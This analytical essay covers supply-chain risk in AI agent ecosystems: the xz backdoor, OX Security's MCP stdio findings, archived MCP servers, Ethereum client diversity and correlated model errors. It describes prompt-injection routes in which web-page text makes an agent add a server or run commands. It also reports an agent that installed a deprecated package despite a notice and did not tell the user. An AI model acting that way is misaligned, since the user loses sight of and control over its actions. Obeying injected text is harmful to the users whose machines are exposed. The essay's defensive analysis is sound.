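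A person can't make that decision for every package an agent wants. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, notes that these figures leave out indirect dependencies. At 350 a month, a developer would face about a dozen requests a day. An automatic delay for every package, with a person deciding only when an agent asks for an exception, would be much more manageable.

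### The xz backdoor

A one-day wait would have been far too short to catch the backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2021, did useful work, and could publish releases by 2023. In February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a hidden backdoor. On some systems, it would have let anyone with a particular key run commands through the remote login service.

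The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributors download and compile.

| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | No. Jia Tan was entitled to sign the release. |
| Trusted publishing and attestations | Not by themselves. If the workflow had built the archive from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the script there, where others could see it. |
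| Rebuilding from the release archive | No. The rebuilt program would contain the backdoor too. |
| Rebuilding from the repository | Possibly. The result would lack the backdoor and so differ from the distributed program. |
| Hash pinning | Only for those who stayed on an earlier version. |
| A delay of one to three days | No. The release was available for 34 days before anyone raised the alarm. |

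Even comparing the release archive with the repository might have failed in practice. Release archives for projects like xz normally contain generated files that are not in the repository, so people expected some differences and had little reason to investigate another.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident while measuring performance. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. If the backdoor had been faster, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

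xz is still a case of compromise and not capture, even though the person who made the change was authorised to make releases. Jia Tan hid a means of breaking into other people's computers, which no maintainer has a right to do. But a check on who published the release is as useless here as it is against capture. The same thing can happen further up the agent stack. The security company Bishop Fox cites postmark-mcp, an MCP package that turned malicious after a clean history, as a reason to review a package again before each update.

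Waiting did protect many Linux users, but they waited for months. The stable editions of Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had not yet adopted the new version of xz, while several test editions had. Waiting usually delays urgent fixes too, but the maintainers of these stable editions avoid much of that delay by applying fixes from newer releases to the older version they ship. An agent runtime could get similar protection if its maintainers kept one slow-moving version and added only security fixes to it. This takes a lot of skilled work, which is easier to justify for one runtime with millions of users than for ten small ones.

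## The official MCP code: flaws inherited across a network

Signing, pinning and waiting protect users from a bad new release, but they do little against a weakness that has been in the official code from the start, because the rightful maintainers published it and every copy matches its hash. In April 2026 the company OX Security claimed to have found such a weakness in MCP, the protocol agents use to connect to tools, in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. Anthropic, which created MCP and gave it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, had already told OX that the behaviour was intended.

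### How an MCP client starts a local server

An MCP client is the part of an agent runtime or code editor that connects to MCP servers. It reaches a remote server over the web. For a server on the same machine it usually uses stdio, named after the standard input and output channels through which programs exchange text. In the versions that OX tested, the connection took four steps:

1. The client reads a configuration entry that names a command and its arguments, for example to run a particular Python file.
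2. The client runs the command, which starts the server as a new process with the client's own permissions.
3. The two programs exchange opening messages to confirm that both use MCP.
4. If that works, the agent can use the server's tools. If not, the client reports an error.

The client will therefore run any program named in the entry. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* points out that even a command unrelated to MCP runs before it produces an error. This order is hard to avoid because a client cannot exchange messages with a program that has not started. It is dangerous when an outsider can write or change the entry. People who configure their own laptops gain no new power from it, since they could run the same command themselves.

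### Who should check the command

OX's researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let developers configure their own stdio server, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They went on to find many other programs whose configuration an outsider could influence. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts these into four groups:

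- Some programs had an open settings page. LangFlow, IBM's open-source tool for building agents, gave a session token to any visitor, who could then add a stdio server.
- Some had incomplete filters. Flowise's developers allowed only a few commands, but one of those could start other programs, so OX got past the filter in a single step.
- Some let an agent edit its own settings. Text on a web page could make the agent in Windsurf, a code editor, add a server, which the editor then started without asking the user.
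- Some accepted stdio entries that their web pages did not offer. Letta, a platform for agents with memory, showed users only remote connections, but its servers also accepted a stdio entry when OX altered the request.

OX ran commands on six live services with paying customers. This is good evidence that the mistake is common and that experienced developers make it.

OX Security's announcement replaces the last group with malicious registry listings, because nine of 11 MCP registries accepted a test server it submitted. That is a weakness, but it has little to do with stdio. A malicious server can harm whoever installs it, just as a malicious skill from ClawHub can. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* names GitHub as an exception in OX's testing, so screening at installation is possible.

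Anthropic published no separate statement, and its reply reached the public mainly through OX. The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report* quotes the reply as "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". However, VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes that description to OX and reports that the only word Anthropic put on record was "expected". Nine days after OX first contacted it in January, Anthropic added a note to its security guidance that developers should use stdio adapters with caution.

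VentureBeat sets out the reasoning behind Anthropic's position. Anyone who can write to the configuration already has authority to run commands on that machine. Stdio exists to start local programs, so restricting what it may start would either break it or move the attack into the program it starts. The maintainers of LangChain and FastMCP, two popular libraries for building agents and MCP servers, gave OX similar answers. According to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* on bdtechtalks, the maintainers also want a universal standard that puts few limits on developers.

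Anthropic is right that using stdio does not by itself make a program vulnerable. OX claims in its announcement that any developer building on the official code inherits the exposure, but in its technical post it calls a fixed command the "intended behavior" and applies "bad practice" only to commands taken from user input. A library also can't distinguish these cases on its own, because the text it receives doesn't show whether the developer or a stranger typed it.

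The Flowise case is a problem for both Anthropic's position and OX's. Flowise's developers checked their input, as Anthropic says developers should, but the check didn't work. OX wants Anthropic to put a list of permitted commands into the official SDKs, but a list that restricted only the command and not its arguments would fail in the same way.

OX Security's better proposal is for the developer to list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only among them. This would have blocked the attack on LangFlow if each entry included its arguments, and developers could still start any local server they wanted. Code editors would need an exception because their users expect to add their own servers. OX also suggests a setting that developers must switch on before the SDK will run arbitrary commands. The setting would warn developers and give reviewers something to search for, though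 it would block nothing by itself.

Anthropic's argument is weakest for agents like the one in Windsurf, which has permission to edit the configuration but may be following a stranger's instructions. Its permission to write the file therefore doesn't prove that the user wants the result. Cursor and Claude Code ask the user to approve the edit, but this helps only if they show the user what command will run. VentureBeat doubts that they make this clear.

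Changing the SDKs also makes practical sense, because if dozens of teams each have to find and repair the same mistake, some will be slow and some will never do it. Of the ten products in OX Security's announcement, three had a patch, one had added a warning, and OX listed the other six only as "reported". OX exaggerates when it claims that a change by Anthropic would have "instantly" protected millions of users, because they would still have had to install the update, and some programs would have needed new code. Even so, a safer SDK would prevent many future cases with fairly little effort, and a note recommending caution is a poor substitute for it.

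### How OX reached 150 million and 200,000

The case studies are stronger evidence than the headline figures. OX Security attributes the 150 million downloads to the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust SDKs. flyingpenguin breaks the number down differently, into the Python SDK, LiteLLM and FastMCP:

$$73 + 57 + 22 = 152 \text{ million.}$$

The second account is more plausible. Practical DevSecOps' *MCP Security Statistics 2026 Report* (2026) reports over 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript SDKs in December 2025. At that rate, the total for four languages would have passed 150 million in under two months. The three parts may also cover only about a month, since LiteLLM would reach 57 million downloads in three to four weeks at the 15 to 20 million a week that PyPI reports.

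The combined total also counts some installations twice, because installing a package that depends on the SDK downloads the SDK too. If every download of LiteLLM and FastMCP had also fetched the SDK, the 152 million downloads would represent only 73 million installations. Many of those would be automated builds, and many others would belong to developers who hard-code the command and so have nothing to fix.

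The figure of 200,000 vulnerable servers is an extrapolation. According to flyingpenguin, OX identified 7,374 vulnerable public servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. VentureBeat reports that OX scaled this up to 200,000, about 27 times as many, but does not explain the multiplier. A scan can find a program that is open to the internet, but proving that an outsider can run commands on it requires trying, which OX claims to have done on six live services. flyingpenguin's statement that OX took over thousands of servers goes beyond that claim.

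People also stated the number with more certainty as they repeated it. OX's announcement gives a maximum of "up to 200,000". OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, a page advertising a summary of the research, turns that into a minimum, "200K+ exposed servers". VentureBeat first calls the number an estimate and later writes that OX "documented" 200,000 servers. The evidence supports several thousand reachable servers and six confirmed break-ins, plus an unknown number of vulnerable programs on private networks.

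### Flaws in a specification and flaws in a library

OX and Anthropic also disagree about what would have to change. A flaw in the specification affects every program that follows it, but another team working from the same specification may avoid a mistake that one team made in its own library. A useful test is whether a program could follow the specification completely without having the weakness.

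By this test, the requirement to start a local program comes from the specification, as FastMCP's maintainers told OX. A new client written from scratch would also have to start one. Accepting any command without checking it against an approved list comes from the libraries, because an SDK could require such a list for user input and still follow the protocol. OX calls the whole problem architectural but also proposes fixing it in the official SDKs.

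Developers can't avoid the problem by choosing another official SDK. There are ten, each for a different programming language, and flyingpenguin reports that all of them behave this way. LangChain's adapter and FastMCP have the same problem because they pass the command on to the official code.

The distinction affects how much of the network a flaw reaches. In the opening section's example, four runtimes each had 20% of installations. A flaw in one runtime's own code would affect 20% of the network, while a flaw in the specification they all follow would affect 80%. Adding a fifth runtime would not help, because it would follow the same specification and have the same flaw.

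Five security advisories for the official TypeScript SDK were published on 20 October 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *MCP-SDK*, explains that two of them required only an update, while the other three also required developers to change their own code or settings.

| Flaw in the TypeScript SDK | Is the update enough? |
|---|---|
| A server can send one client's answers to another client | No. Developers must stop sharing one server object among clients |
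| A server accepts login tokens issued for a different service | No. Developers must turn on the new check and supply the token's intended recipient |
| A single request can use up the server's memory | No. Developers must set a limit |
| A client forwards keys and other private data when a server redirects it to another website | Yes, but owners should replace any keys that may have leaked |
| Experimental tasks are not tied to the session that started them | Yes |

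The first flaw arose from the way MCP matches answers to requests. Each request carries a number, and the SDK's clients all count up from zero, so two clients will normally both send a request numbered 0. If a server handled both clients through one shared object, the SDK could deliver the first client's answer, which might contain a customer's records, to the second.

The flaw is in the library rather than the protocol, because the older line of the same SDK had been free of it since version 1.26.0 under the same protocol. But the flaw also spread through example code. Until the fix, the official guides for four add-on packages showed a single shared server being created at startup. Developers who followed them now have the mistake in their own programs, where a library update can't remove it. An independent implementation would have avoided the SDK's bug, though its users could still have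 copied the shared-server setup from a tutorial.

The SDK's maintainers dealt with this by making the new version refuse to share a server, so an affected program stops working until someone rewrites it. They were more cautious about the token check and the memory limit, which are both off by default, so a company may install the update, see the new version number in its inventory and remain exposed. The maintainers could also accept broken programs in exchange for a safe default in stdio, as they did for the shared server. That would be more disruptive because running a configured command, unlike sending answers to the wrong client, has many legitimate uses.

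### The specification of July 2026

Changing the specification can remove a risk from every implementation that adopts the new version. MCP's maintainers published a large revision dated 28 July 2026. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), published a month earlier, summarizes an analysis by Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. The revision removed server-initiated prompts and the opening exchange that set up a lasting session. It also made OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting programs access to services, mandatory for authentication.

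The revision moved some work to developers. A server no longer has to store information about a client between requests, which makes it easier to run many copies of the server. Instead, the client may keep the record of an unfinished job and send it back with each request. A malicious client could alter that record to reach someone else's data, so the server has to check cryptographically that the record is unchanged.

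Some information now appears both in the web headers of a request and in the message itself. A firewall that reads the headers and a server that reads the message could receive different instructions from the same request. Akamai also warns that a client can start a resource-intensive task and abandon it, so developers need to set quotas.

Every team that writes an independent implementation has these duties, and each can make different mistakes in carrying them out. None of the changes that SC Media lists restricts which commands a client may run, so the dispute over stdio is unchanged.

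### Archived servers that agents still install

A new specification or a patched library helps only people who adopt it. Anthropic once published a set of reference MCP servers, small programs that showed developers how to connect an agent to services such as GitHub. The repository for many of them has been archived since May 2025, with a notice that it will receive no more security updates. GitHub now maintains its own server, but agents still install the old one, according to a study by the security company Glow that Help Net Security covered in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*.

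Glow's research team, Glow Labs, read a sample of transcripts from real coding sessions. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the old package's name from its model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the package by name. The team found the pattern in Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, among others, and with models from three companies.

The sample included only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98% describes where the bad choices came from and doesn't measure how often agents make them. If agents set up 1,000 servers, the percentage could be the same whether 10 or 500 of them were deprecated. The study does show that the problem exists across several products.

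Download counts suggest that the old packages are still in wide use. They have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025, or roughly 250,000 a week. The old GitHub server alone had 185,239 downloads in one recent week. Automated builds inflate these counts, and some downloads come from people who set up the server years ago or followed an old tutorial, so the share due to agents' choices is unknown.

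Glow found four serious vulnerabilities in the archived servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Malicious text on a page can make the agent use that server to run any command on the machine, even though the user approved only web browsing. Glow has seen no attacks that use this vulnerability. The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope because the server is unmaintained.

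An implementation can therefore stay dominant after its maintainers have left. People wrote about the reference servers while they were current, and models learned the servers' names from that writing. A developer choosing a server today might notice that the repository has been archived. But in one session, an agent looked up the package, received a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

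Popularity also makes such a package hard to remove. npm blocks the removal of an established package if it has more than one owner, if another public package depends on it, or if it had at least 300 downloads in the past week. The old GitHub server has six owners, so npm blocks its removal, and an attacker could target any of the six accounts.

Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, described four possible fixes to Help Net Security:

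1. The makers of agent runtimes could refuse deprecated servers or warn the user, including about servers already on the machine. Cohen objects that every runtime would have to do it. That is true of a complete solution, but each one that did would protect its own users, and a few runtimes have most of them. The check should be part of the runtime's code, because a model may ignore the notice.
2. Model developers could update what their models know. Cohen thinks the cost makes this unlikely. Developers do train new models regularly, but the old tutorials remain online, so a new model may learn the same names.
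3. The packages' owners could fix the vulnerabilities. Cohen calls this "the only fix that protects people who keep using these servers".
4. Security companies could inspect an agent's actions just before the runtime carries them out, using connection points that many runtimes already provide. This works now, but only for customers who install the product, and Glow is a security company.

The owners' fix seems the most urgent, because it could reach existing users through an ordinary update and involves only four known flaws. If the maintainers don't want to repair the old servers, they could publish one last version that prints a warning and names the replacement. A stricter version could refuse to start, which would break working programs but ensure that nobody was unknowingly exposed. Checks in the runtimes would then cover new installations.

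### Conformance tests and a second implementation

Moving away from a dominant implementation is easier if developers can show that a replacement works with everything else. A conformance test sends a program a set of messages and checks its answers against the specification. A good set of tests lets a new team find its mistakes without copying the official code.

Tests of this kind could have caught some of the October flaws. For example, a tester could connect two clients that both number their requests from zero, and check that each receives its own answers. A test with only one client would have passed. The tester could also present a token issued for a different service and check that the server refuses it.

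Conformance tests would not have caught the stdio problem, because a client that runs the configured command is doing what the specification requires. A badly designed test might even fail a safer client for refusing a command. Test writers also have to take the expected answers from the specification, because if they get them by running the official SDK, its mistakes become the standard everyone else has to meet.

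The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's core protocols, uses a second implementation to test a protocol's specification. Its 1996 rules required at least two independent implementations, from different code bases, before a protocol could advance beyond the first stage of standardisation. Since 2011 there have been two stages, and reaching the second requires wide deployment and at least two independent implementations that work together. If two teams can build compatible programs without sharing code, the specification probably contains what an implementer needs. If the programs don't work together, the teams have found a gap that the dominant implementation would otherwise have filled by default. Many protocols in everyday use never go past the first stage, so the rule does not prevent anyone from adopting a protocol early.

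Web SQL, a proposed standard for keeping a database inside a web browser, failed a similar requirement. Apple, Google and Opera all shipped it, but all three used SQLite, an open-source database. The draft told implementers to support the query language of one particular version of SQLite instead of defining the language itself. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, objected to turning one program's behaviour into a web standard. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes web standards, stopped work on Web SQL in November 2010 because it lacked independent implementations.

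The decision had a drawback, since SQLite was reliable and many developers liked Web SQL, which Chrome went on supporting for over a decade. But standardising Web SQL would have required any new browser to use SQLite or copy its behaviour, quirks included, and SQLite's developers could have changed how the web worked by changing their own code.

MCP would have difficulty meeting a strict version of the rule. Its ten official SDKs belong to one project, and LangChain's adapter and FastMCP rely on official code, so the twelve are not independent implementations. An evaluator would have to look for clients and servers written from the specification alone. Even those programs would start whatever local command their configuration named, so the rule would not have removed the weakness OX describes. It would have been more useful against gaps that developers fill by copying the official SDK.

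The IETF's rule also sets no upper limit on one implementation's share of the network. A protocol can have two good implementations while nearly everyone runs the same one. Even if both are widely used, two programs written separately may still fail together.

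## Ethereum's clients: diversity with measurable thresholds

Ethereum's developers would like no single program to run as much as a third of the network. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together with no company in charge. Anyone can join by running a program called a client. Separate teams write several clients, in different programming languages, from one specification. *Client diversity*, a page on Ethereum's website, explains that a bug in one client is less dangerous when most of the network runs other clients.

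### How a block becomes final

Participants called validators decide which transactions enter the ledger. To become one, a person locks up at least 32 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) as a deposit, or stake. The Block's *Ethereum staking hits record as yields fall and Solana activity grows* (2026) reports that 43.8 million ETH, nearly 36% of the supply, was staked at the end of September.

Each validator depends on two programs. An execution client, such as Geth, Nethermind or Besu, processes transactions and computes account balances. A consensus client, such as Prysm, Lighthouse or Teku, communicates with other validators and selects which version of the chain to vote for. A bug in either program can make a validator vote for the wrong chain or fail to vote.

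In each 12-second slot, one validator may propose a block, which is a batch of new transactions. Every validator votes once per epoch, a period of 32 slots. A checkpoint that gets votes from two-thirds of the stake is "justified", and it normally becomes final when the next checkpoint also gets two-thirds. Finality takes about 13 minutes, after which exchanges and other businesses treat the transactions as irreversible.

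### One third and two thirds

Suppose an execution client has a bug and accepts an invalid block. Validators that run it build on that block, and all the others reject it. In *Ethereum Client Diversity Part 2*, an article for the staking company Kiln, Rannou (2024) works out how the outcome depends on $x$, the share of the stake that runs the faulty client.

| Share on the faulty client | What happens | Rannou's estimate of the loss per affected validator |
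|---|---|---|
| Below one third | The others still have two-thirds and finalise the correct chain | 0.002 ETH over 12 hours |
| Between one third and two thirds | Neither side has two-thirds, so nothing becomes final | 0.0125 ETH over 12 hours |
| Above two thirds | The faulty side finalises the invalid block | At least 22 of 32 ETH for most, if the community rejects the block |

When nothing has become final for four epochs, Ethereum starts an "inactivity leak". The leak takes stake from validators that aren't voting, slowly at first and then faster, until the voting validators hold two-thirds of the remaining stake. If a faulty client's validators hold less than two-thirds of all stake, their operators can limit their losses by installing a fix or switching clients.

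Above two-thirds, switching is no longer safe. A vote for the correct chain would contradict the votes that finalised the invalid one, and Ethereum punishes contradictory votes by "slashing", which confiscates stake. The penalty grows with the number of validators slashed together, up to the whole deposit. Most operators would have to wait while the leak on the correct chain consumed their stake. The correct chain can finalise again when each faulty validator has only a fraction $r$ of its stake left, where

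$$\frac{1-x}{(1-x)+xr} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{1-x}{2x}.$$

For $x = 0.7$, $r$ is about 0.21 and a validator with 32 ETH loses 25 ETH, which agrees with Rannou's figure. For $x = 0.84$, Geth's estimated share in January 2024, the loss is 29 ETH. Withdrawing early would save only the first few validators in the exit queue. Rannou estimates that 700,000 validators would need about 388 days to leave through the queue, while the leak would burn a whole balance in about 50 days.

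The community could step in before then. *What Happens If We Finalize an Invalid Block?*, a planning document on a note-sharing site for Ethereum developers, compares three responses. Developers could roll the chain back, which would also undo honest trades and break the promise that finalized blocks are permanent. They could accept the invalid block, which might be tolerable after a small accounting error but not after someone had created billions of ETH from nothing. Or they could let the leak run, which would leave two competing chains for weeks or months. No invalid block has become final on Ethereum's main network.

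The document recommends keeping every combination of clients below 33% so that an invalid block can never become final. Staying below two-thirds would be enough for that, but the stricter limit also keeps the network finalising when a client fails and leaves some margin in case two fail together.

### From the 2016 attack to the Nethermind bug

The thresholds did not yet exist in September 2016, when Ethereum relied on miners, who competed to add blocks by using computing power. An attacker filled blocks with an operation that had a low fee but made every node read from its disk. In *Transaction spam attack*, Buterin (2016) reported about 50,000 disk reads per block. Some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to check, and the network produced blocks two to three times more slowly. In *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack*, Wilcke (2016) urged miners to switch from Geth, the dominant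 client, to Parity, which another team had written.

*Client diversity* cites this attack as proof that diversity works, because the other clients did not share Geth's vulnerability. Reports from the time are less clear-cut. Buterin wrote that no client had fully halted, and he gave emergency settings for both Geth and Parity. As the attacks continued, most hit Geth, but some affected Parity, according to CoinDesk's *So, Ethereum's Blockchain is Still Under Attack…*. The protocol set the operation's low price, so every client had to do the work, and Buterin's long-term remedy was to raise the price for all of them. Parity evidently coped better, and miners benefited from having a working alternative on the day.

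The Nethermind bug is a clear example of a client failure that affected less than one third of validators. On 21 January 2024, several versions of the client began rejecting blocks. Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug* reports that the bug affected 8% of validators and that the developers resolved it within four hours. Voting participation fell to about 91% and no inactivity leak began, according to Figment's *Navigating the Nethermind Execution Client Issue* (2024).

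The Nethermind bug caused alarm because Besu had also failed that month and about 84% of validators used Geth. Operators began to leave Geth, and its estimated share fell to 78% after a week (Blockworks, *Big Geth users are diversifying their clients following Nethermind bug*) and to about 72% some weeks later (DL News, *A bug in top Ethereum software could be catastrophic*). By late May it was below two-thirds.

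Blockworks describes the first week's change as 6% of node operators switching, but the estimates count validators, and one operator can run thousands of them. One company, Allnodes, announced that it had moved all 23,895 of its validators to Besu. DL News gives a total of 923,000 validators, so Allnodes could account for up to 2.6 of the 6 percentage points. The share fell quickly because a few large companies could change it.

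Geth had become dominant because it came first, because the company behind Parity, once its equal in use, stopped developing that client, and because big operators cared about small differences in performance. In *Execution Client Diversity*, Nixo, Behrens and Coffey recommend Nethermind and Besu on behalf of EthStaker, which supports people who stake. They admit that EthStaker had previously chosen not to push operators to leave Geth, because the alternatives weren't reliable enough.

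The threat of losing nearly all their staked ETH had not kept operators away from Geth. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, told DL News that the penalty was so severe that the community might rescue validators rather than enforce it. He favoured capping the loss at 4 of 32 ETH, because people would believe that a smaller penalty would be enforced. This fits the events of 2024, when Geth's share fell from 84% only after two visible failures in other clients and a public campaign, although the penalty was already in place.

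### Several clients wrong at once

The incidents that involved several clients are more troubling, because the thresholds apply to the combined share of every client that makes the same mistake. In May 2023 the main network stopped finalising twice, for four epochs one day and nine the next. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* explains that many validators were sending votes that referred to old blocks. The votes were valid, but Prysm had to reconstruct an earlier state of the ledger to check them, which exhausted the machines it ran on. Teku had a similar weakness. Participation fell to 30.7%, although Prysm had only about a third of the network.

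Lighthouse ignored the old votes and kept working, and the network recovered without intervention. Validators lost an estimated 28 ETH in penalties. Prysm's developers concede that Lighthouse's approach was better on those two days, but add that it could have caused trouble if the network had really split, because Lighthouse would have been discarding votes that others needed. Lighthouse helped because its design differed from Prysm's. A third client that handled old votes as Prysm did would probably have failed too, however different its code.

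Developers try out each upgrade on test networks, where the currency has no value. On 24 February 2025 they activated the Pectra upgrade on one called Holesky. The clients needed the address of the contract that accepts validators' deposits, which differs on each network. Three of the five execution client teams had not set the correct address, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* reports that Besu's developers traced the omission to a specification that gave the address only for the main network.

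Geth, Nethermind and Besu therefore all accepted the same invalid block, and most of Holesky's validators voted for it. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* describes the recovery from the Lighthouse developers' point of view. The execution teams quickly released a patch, but the invalid block was already part of a justified checkpoint. Lighthouse ignores any chain that leaves out a justified checkpoint, so its nodes could not join the correct chain until the developers added a setting to reject that specific block. Because nodes keep extra data until blocks become final, some Lighthouse databases grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte.

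The main network was safe from this omission, since the specification did give its address. But another gap shared by Geth, Nethermind and Besu could affect most of the network. *Client diversity* estimates that the three together ran about 95% of it in October 2025, although none had more than 41%.

Other test networks had the same kind of failure. On Kintsugi, an earlier test network, Nethermind and Besu lacked the same check and accepted an invalid block, according to the *Kintsugi incident report*. Pectra went live on Sepolia nine days after Holesky, and many execution clients could no longer include transactions in blocks. *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* (Beiko, 2025) attributes this to a deposit contract specific to Sepolia and says it could not have happened on the main network.

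In the *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*, a collection of answers from the client teams, Besu's developers propose that a client refuse to start when a value is missing, instead of relying on a default. They would also like the execution clients to share one configuration. Refusing to start is sensible. A shared configuration would have prevented the failure on Holesky, but an error in it would reach every client. It would be safer for each team to enter the values itself and for a program to compare them before an upgrade.

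### The Prysm bug of December 2025

Old votes caused problems again on 4 December 2025, hours after the Fusaka upgrade. A recent change made Prysm reconstruct past states of the ledger to check votes from validators that were out of sync. Some machines tried to process votes for the same checkpoint over 700 times at once. The bug had been on test networks for a month, but nothing there had triggered it.

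The problem affected nearly all Prysm nodes. Offchain Labs counts 248 missed blocks in 1,344 slots, or 18.5%, and about 382 ETH in lost rewards. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025), a study for the research company Flashbots, found that the share of missed slots peaked above 30%. The first reports reached Prysm's developers about 45 minutes after the problem began. An hour later, they announced a workaround, a setting that users could turn on without installing anything. Participation was back above 95% less than three hours after the announcement.

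Participation never fell below 75%, about eight percentage points above the two-thirds needed for finality, so blocks kept becoming final. Offchain Labs credits client diversity and notes that a bug like this in a client with more than a third of the network would have caused a temporary loss of finality. Prysm once had over two-thirds of the network, until a campaign that began in late 2021 persuaded operators to switch clients. The same bug at that time would have stopped finality until the inactivity leak or a fix restored it.

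Offchain Labs also reports that the incident left Lighthouse with more than 56% of the network, according to one tracker. Operators who leave a failing client tend to choose the most popular alternative, so a campaign for diversity can end with a new dominant client.

### Who runs what in 2026

The thresholds are exact, but nobody knows precisely how close each client is to them. On 16 September 2026 three trackers gave incompatible answers about consensus clients, as Adrian, in *Ethereum Client-Diversität*, reports:

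| Tracker | Method | Largest consensus client |
|---|---|---|
| Blockprint | Guesses the client from the way it builds blocks | Teku, 99.83% |
| Miga Labs | Contacts nodes and asks what they run | Lighthouse, 51.32% |
| Rated | Not disclosed | Teku, 53.86% |

Blockprint's figure is certainly wrong. Its developers have abandoned the tool, and it has not been accurate since the Electra upgrade, the consensus half of Pectra, reached the main network in May 2025. The October 2025 shares in *Client diversity*, 42.7% for Lighthouse and 30.9% for Prysm, are also doubtful because they come from the same tool. If Prysm had held 30.9% of the stake and nearly all of it had stopped voting in December, participation should have fallen to about 70%, but it fell only to 75%.

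Miga Labs' figure is more believable, but it measures Lighthouse's share of nodes rather than votes. *Data Methodology*, a page on the site that displays all three trackers, points out that a crawler counts each node once, no matter how many validators depend on it. A hobbyist with one validator therefore counts as much as a company that runs a thousand on a single node. Ethereum weights votes by stake, so Lighthouse's share of the votes could be well above or below 51%.

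Execution clients are harder still to identify, because they leave no recognisable traces on the chain. The best source is a survey by a pseudonymous developer called Sonic, who asks operators what they run and weights the answers by number of validators. Operators have reported for 59.4% of the network, and Sonic fills in the rest by assumption. The uncertainty is large. If 41% of the reporting validators ran Geth, its true share could be anywhere from

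$$0.594 \times 0.41 \approx 24\% \qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.594 \times 0.41 + 0.406 \approx 65\%.$$

*Client diversity* used this survey for its October 2025 estimate of 41% for Geth, 38% for Nethermind and 16% for Besu. *The State of Ethereum in 2026*, by stakefish, a company that runs validators, gives Geth about 50%, Nethermind 25%, Besu 10%, Reth 8% and Erigon 7%. It does not explain its method, so its higher figure for Geth is not evidence that Geth has regained share. Both estimates put Geth between one third and two-thirds.

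### How often separately written programs fail together

Suppose two clients each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. Let $q$ be the chance that one fails in a year when the other does. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = 0.01 \times q.$$

If the failures are independent, $q$ is also 1% and both clients fail with probability 0.01%. If one client's failure gives the other a 30% chance of failing, that probability rises to 0.3%. Relying on a single client carries a 1% chance of total failure each year, so adding the second makes total failure about three times less likely, compared with a hundred times if the failures were independent.

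The chance that at least one client fails rises from 1% to 1.99% if the clients fail independently and to 1.7% if they do not.

Even 0.01% overstates the risk from independent failures, because they would also have to happen at the same time. If each client has a four-hour outage at a random time in the same year, the probability that the two overlap is about $8/8{,}760$, or 0.09%. A shared cause, such as a confusing specification or a vote that takes a lot of computation to check, affects both clients at once. Nearly all the risk of a joint failure therefore comes from shared causes.

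In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but in 1,255 cases at least two versions failed, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict. A likely reason is that some cases are hard for everyone, so programmers who work separately still make mistakes on the same ones.

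Students wrote the programs, which were small, so the factor of ten does not carry over to Ethereum. But Ethereum's record supports the general finding. Besu and Nethermind accepted the same invalid block on Kintsugi, three teams left out the same address on Holesky, and Prysm and Teku both had trouble processing old votes.

By the October 2025 estimate, an execution bug could finalise an invalid block only if both Geth and Nethermind had it, since no set of clients without both of them reaches two-thirds. In the best-documented comparison of the two, they did not share the error. Three days after the Holesky failure, Ethereum's security team received a report that they gave different answers to one cryptographic calculation. *BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue* (2025) reports that Nethermind passed all three of the test cases supplied and Geth passed only one. Someone found the error before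 the upgrade reached the main network by comparing two independent programs, a check that would have been impossible with only one client.

### Agents that share a model

Agents on different runtimes may still share a model and so make the same bad decisions. Using models from different companies should help, but probably less than people expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

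This evidence predates the current models, and it is only indirect evidence about attacks because answering exam questions is a different task from resisting a malicious instruction. An attacker who tests a text beforehand, as PromptMink's creators could have done, can keep only a version that works on several models. $q$ could then be much higher for a deliberate attack than for an accident.

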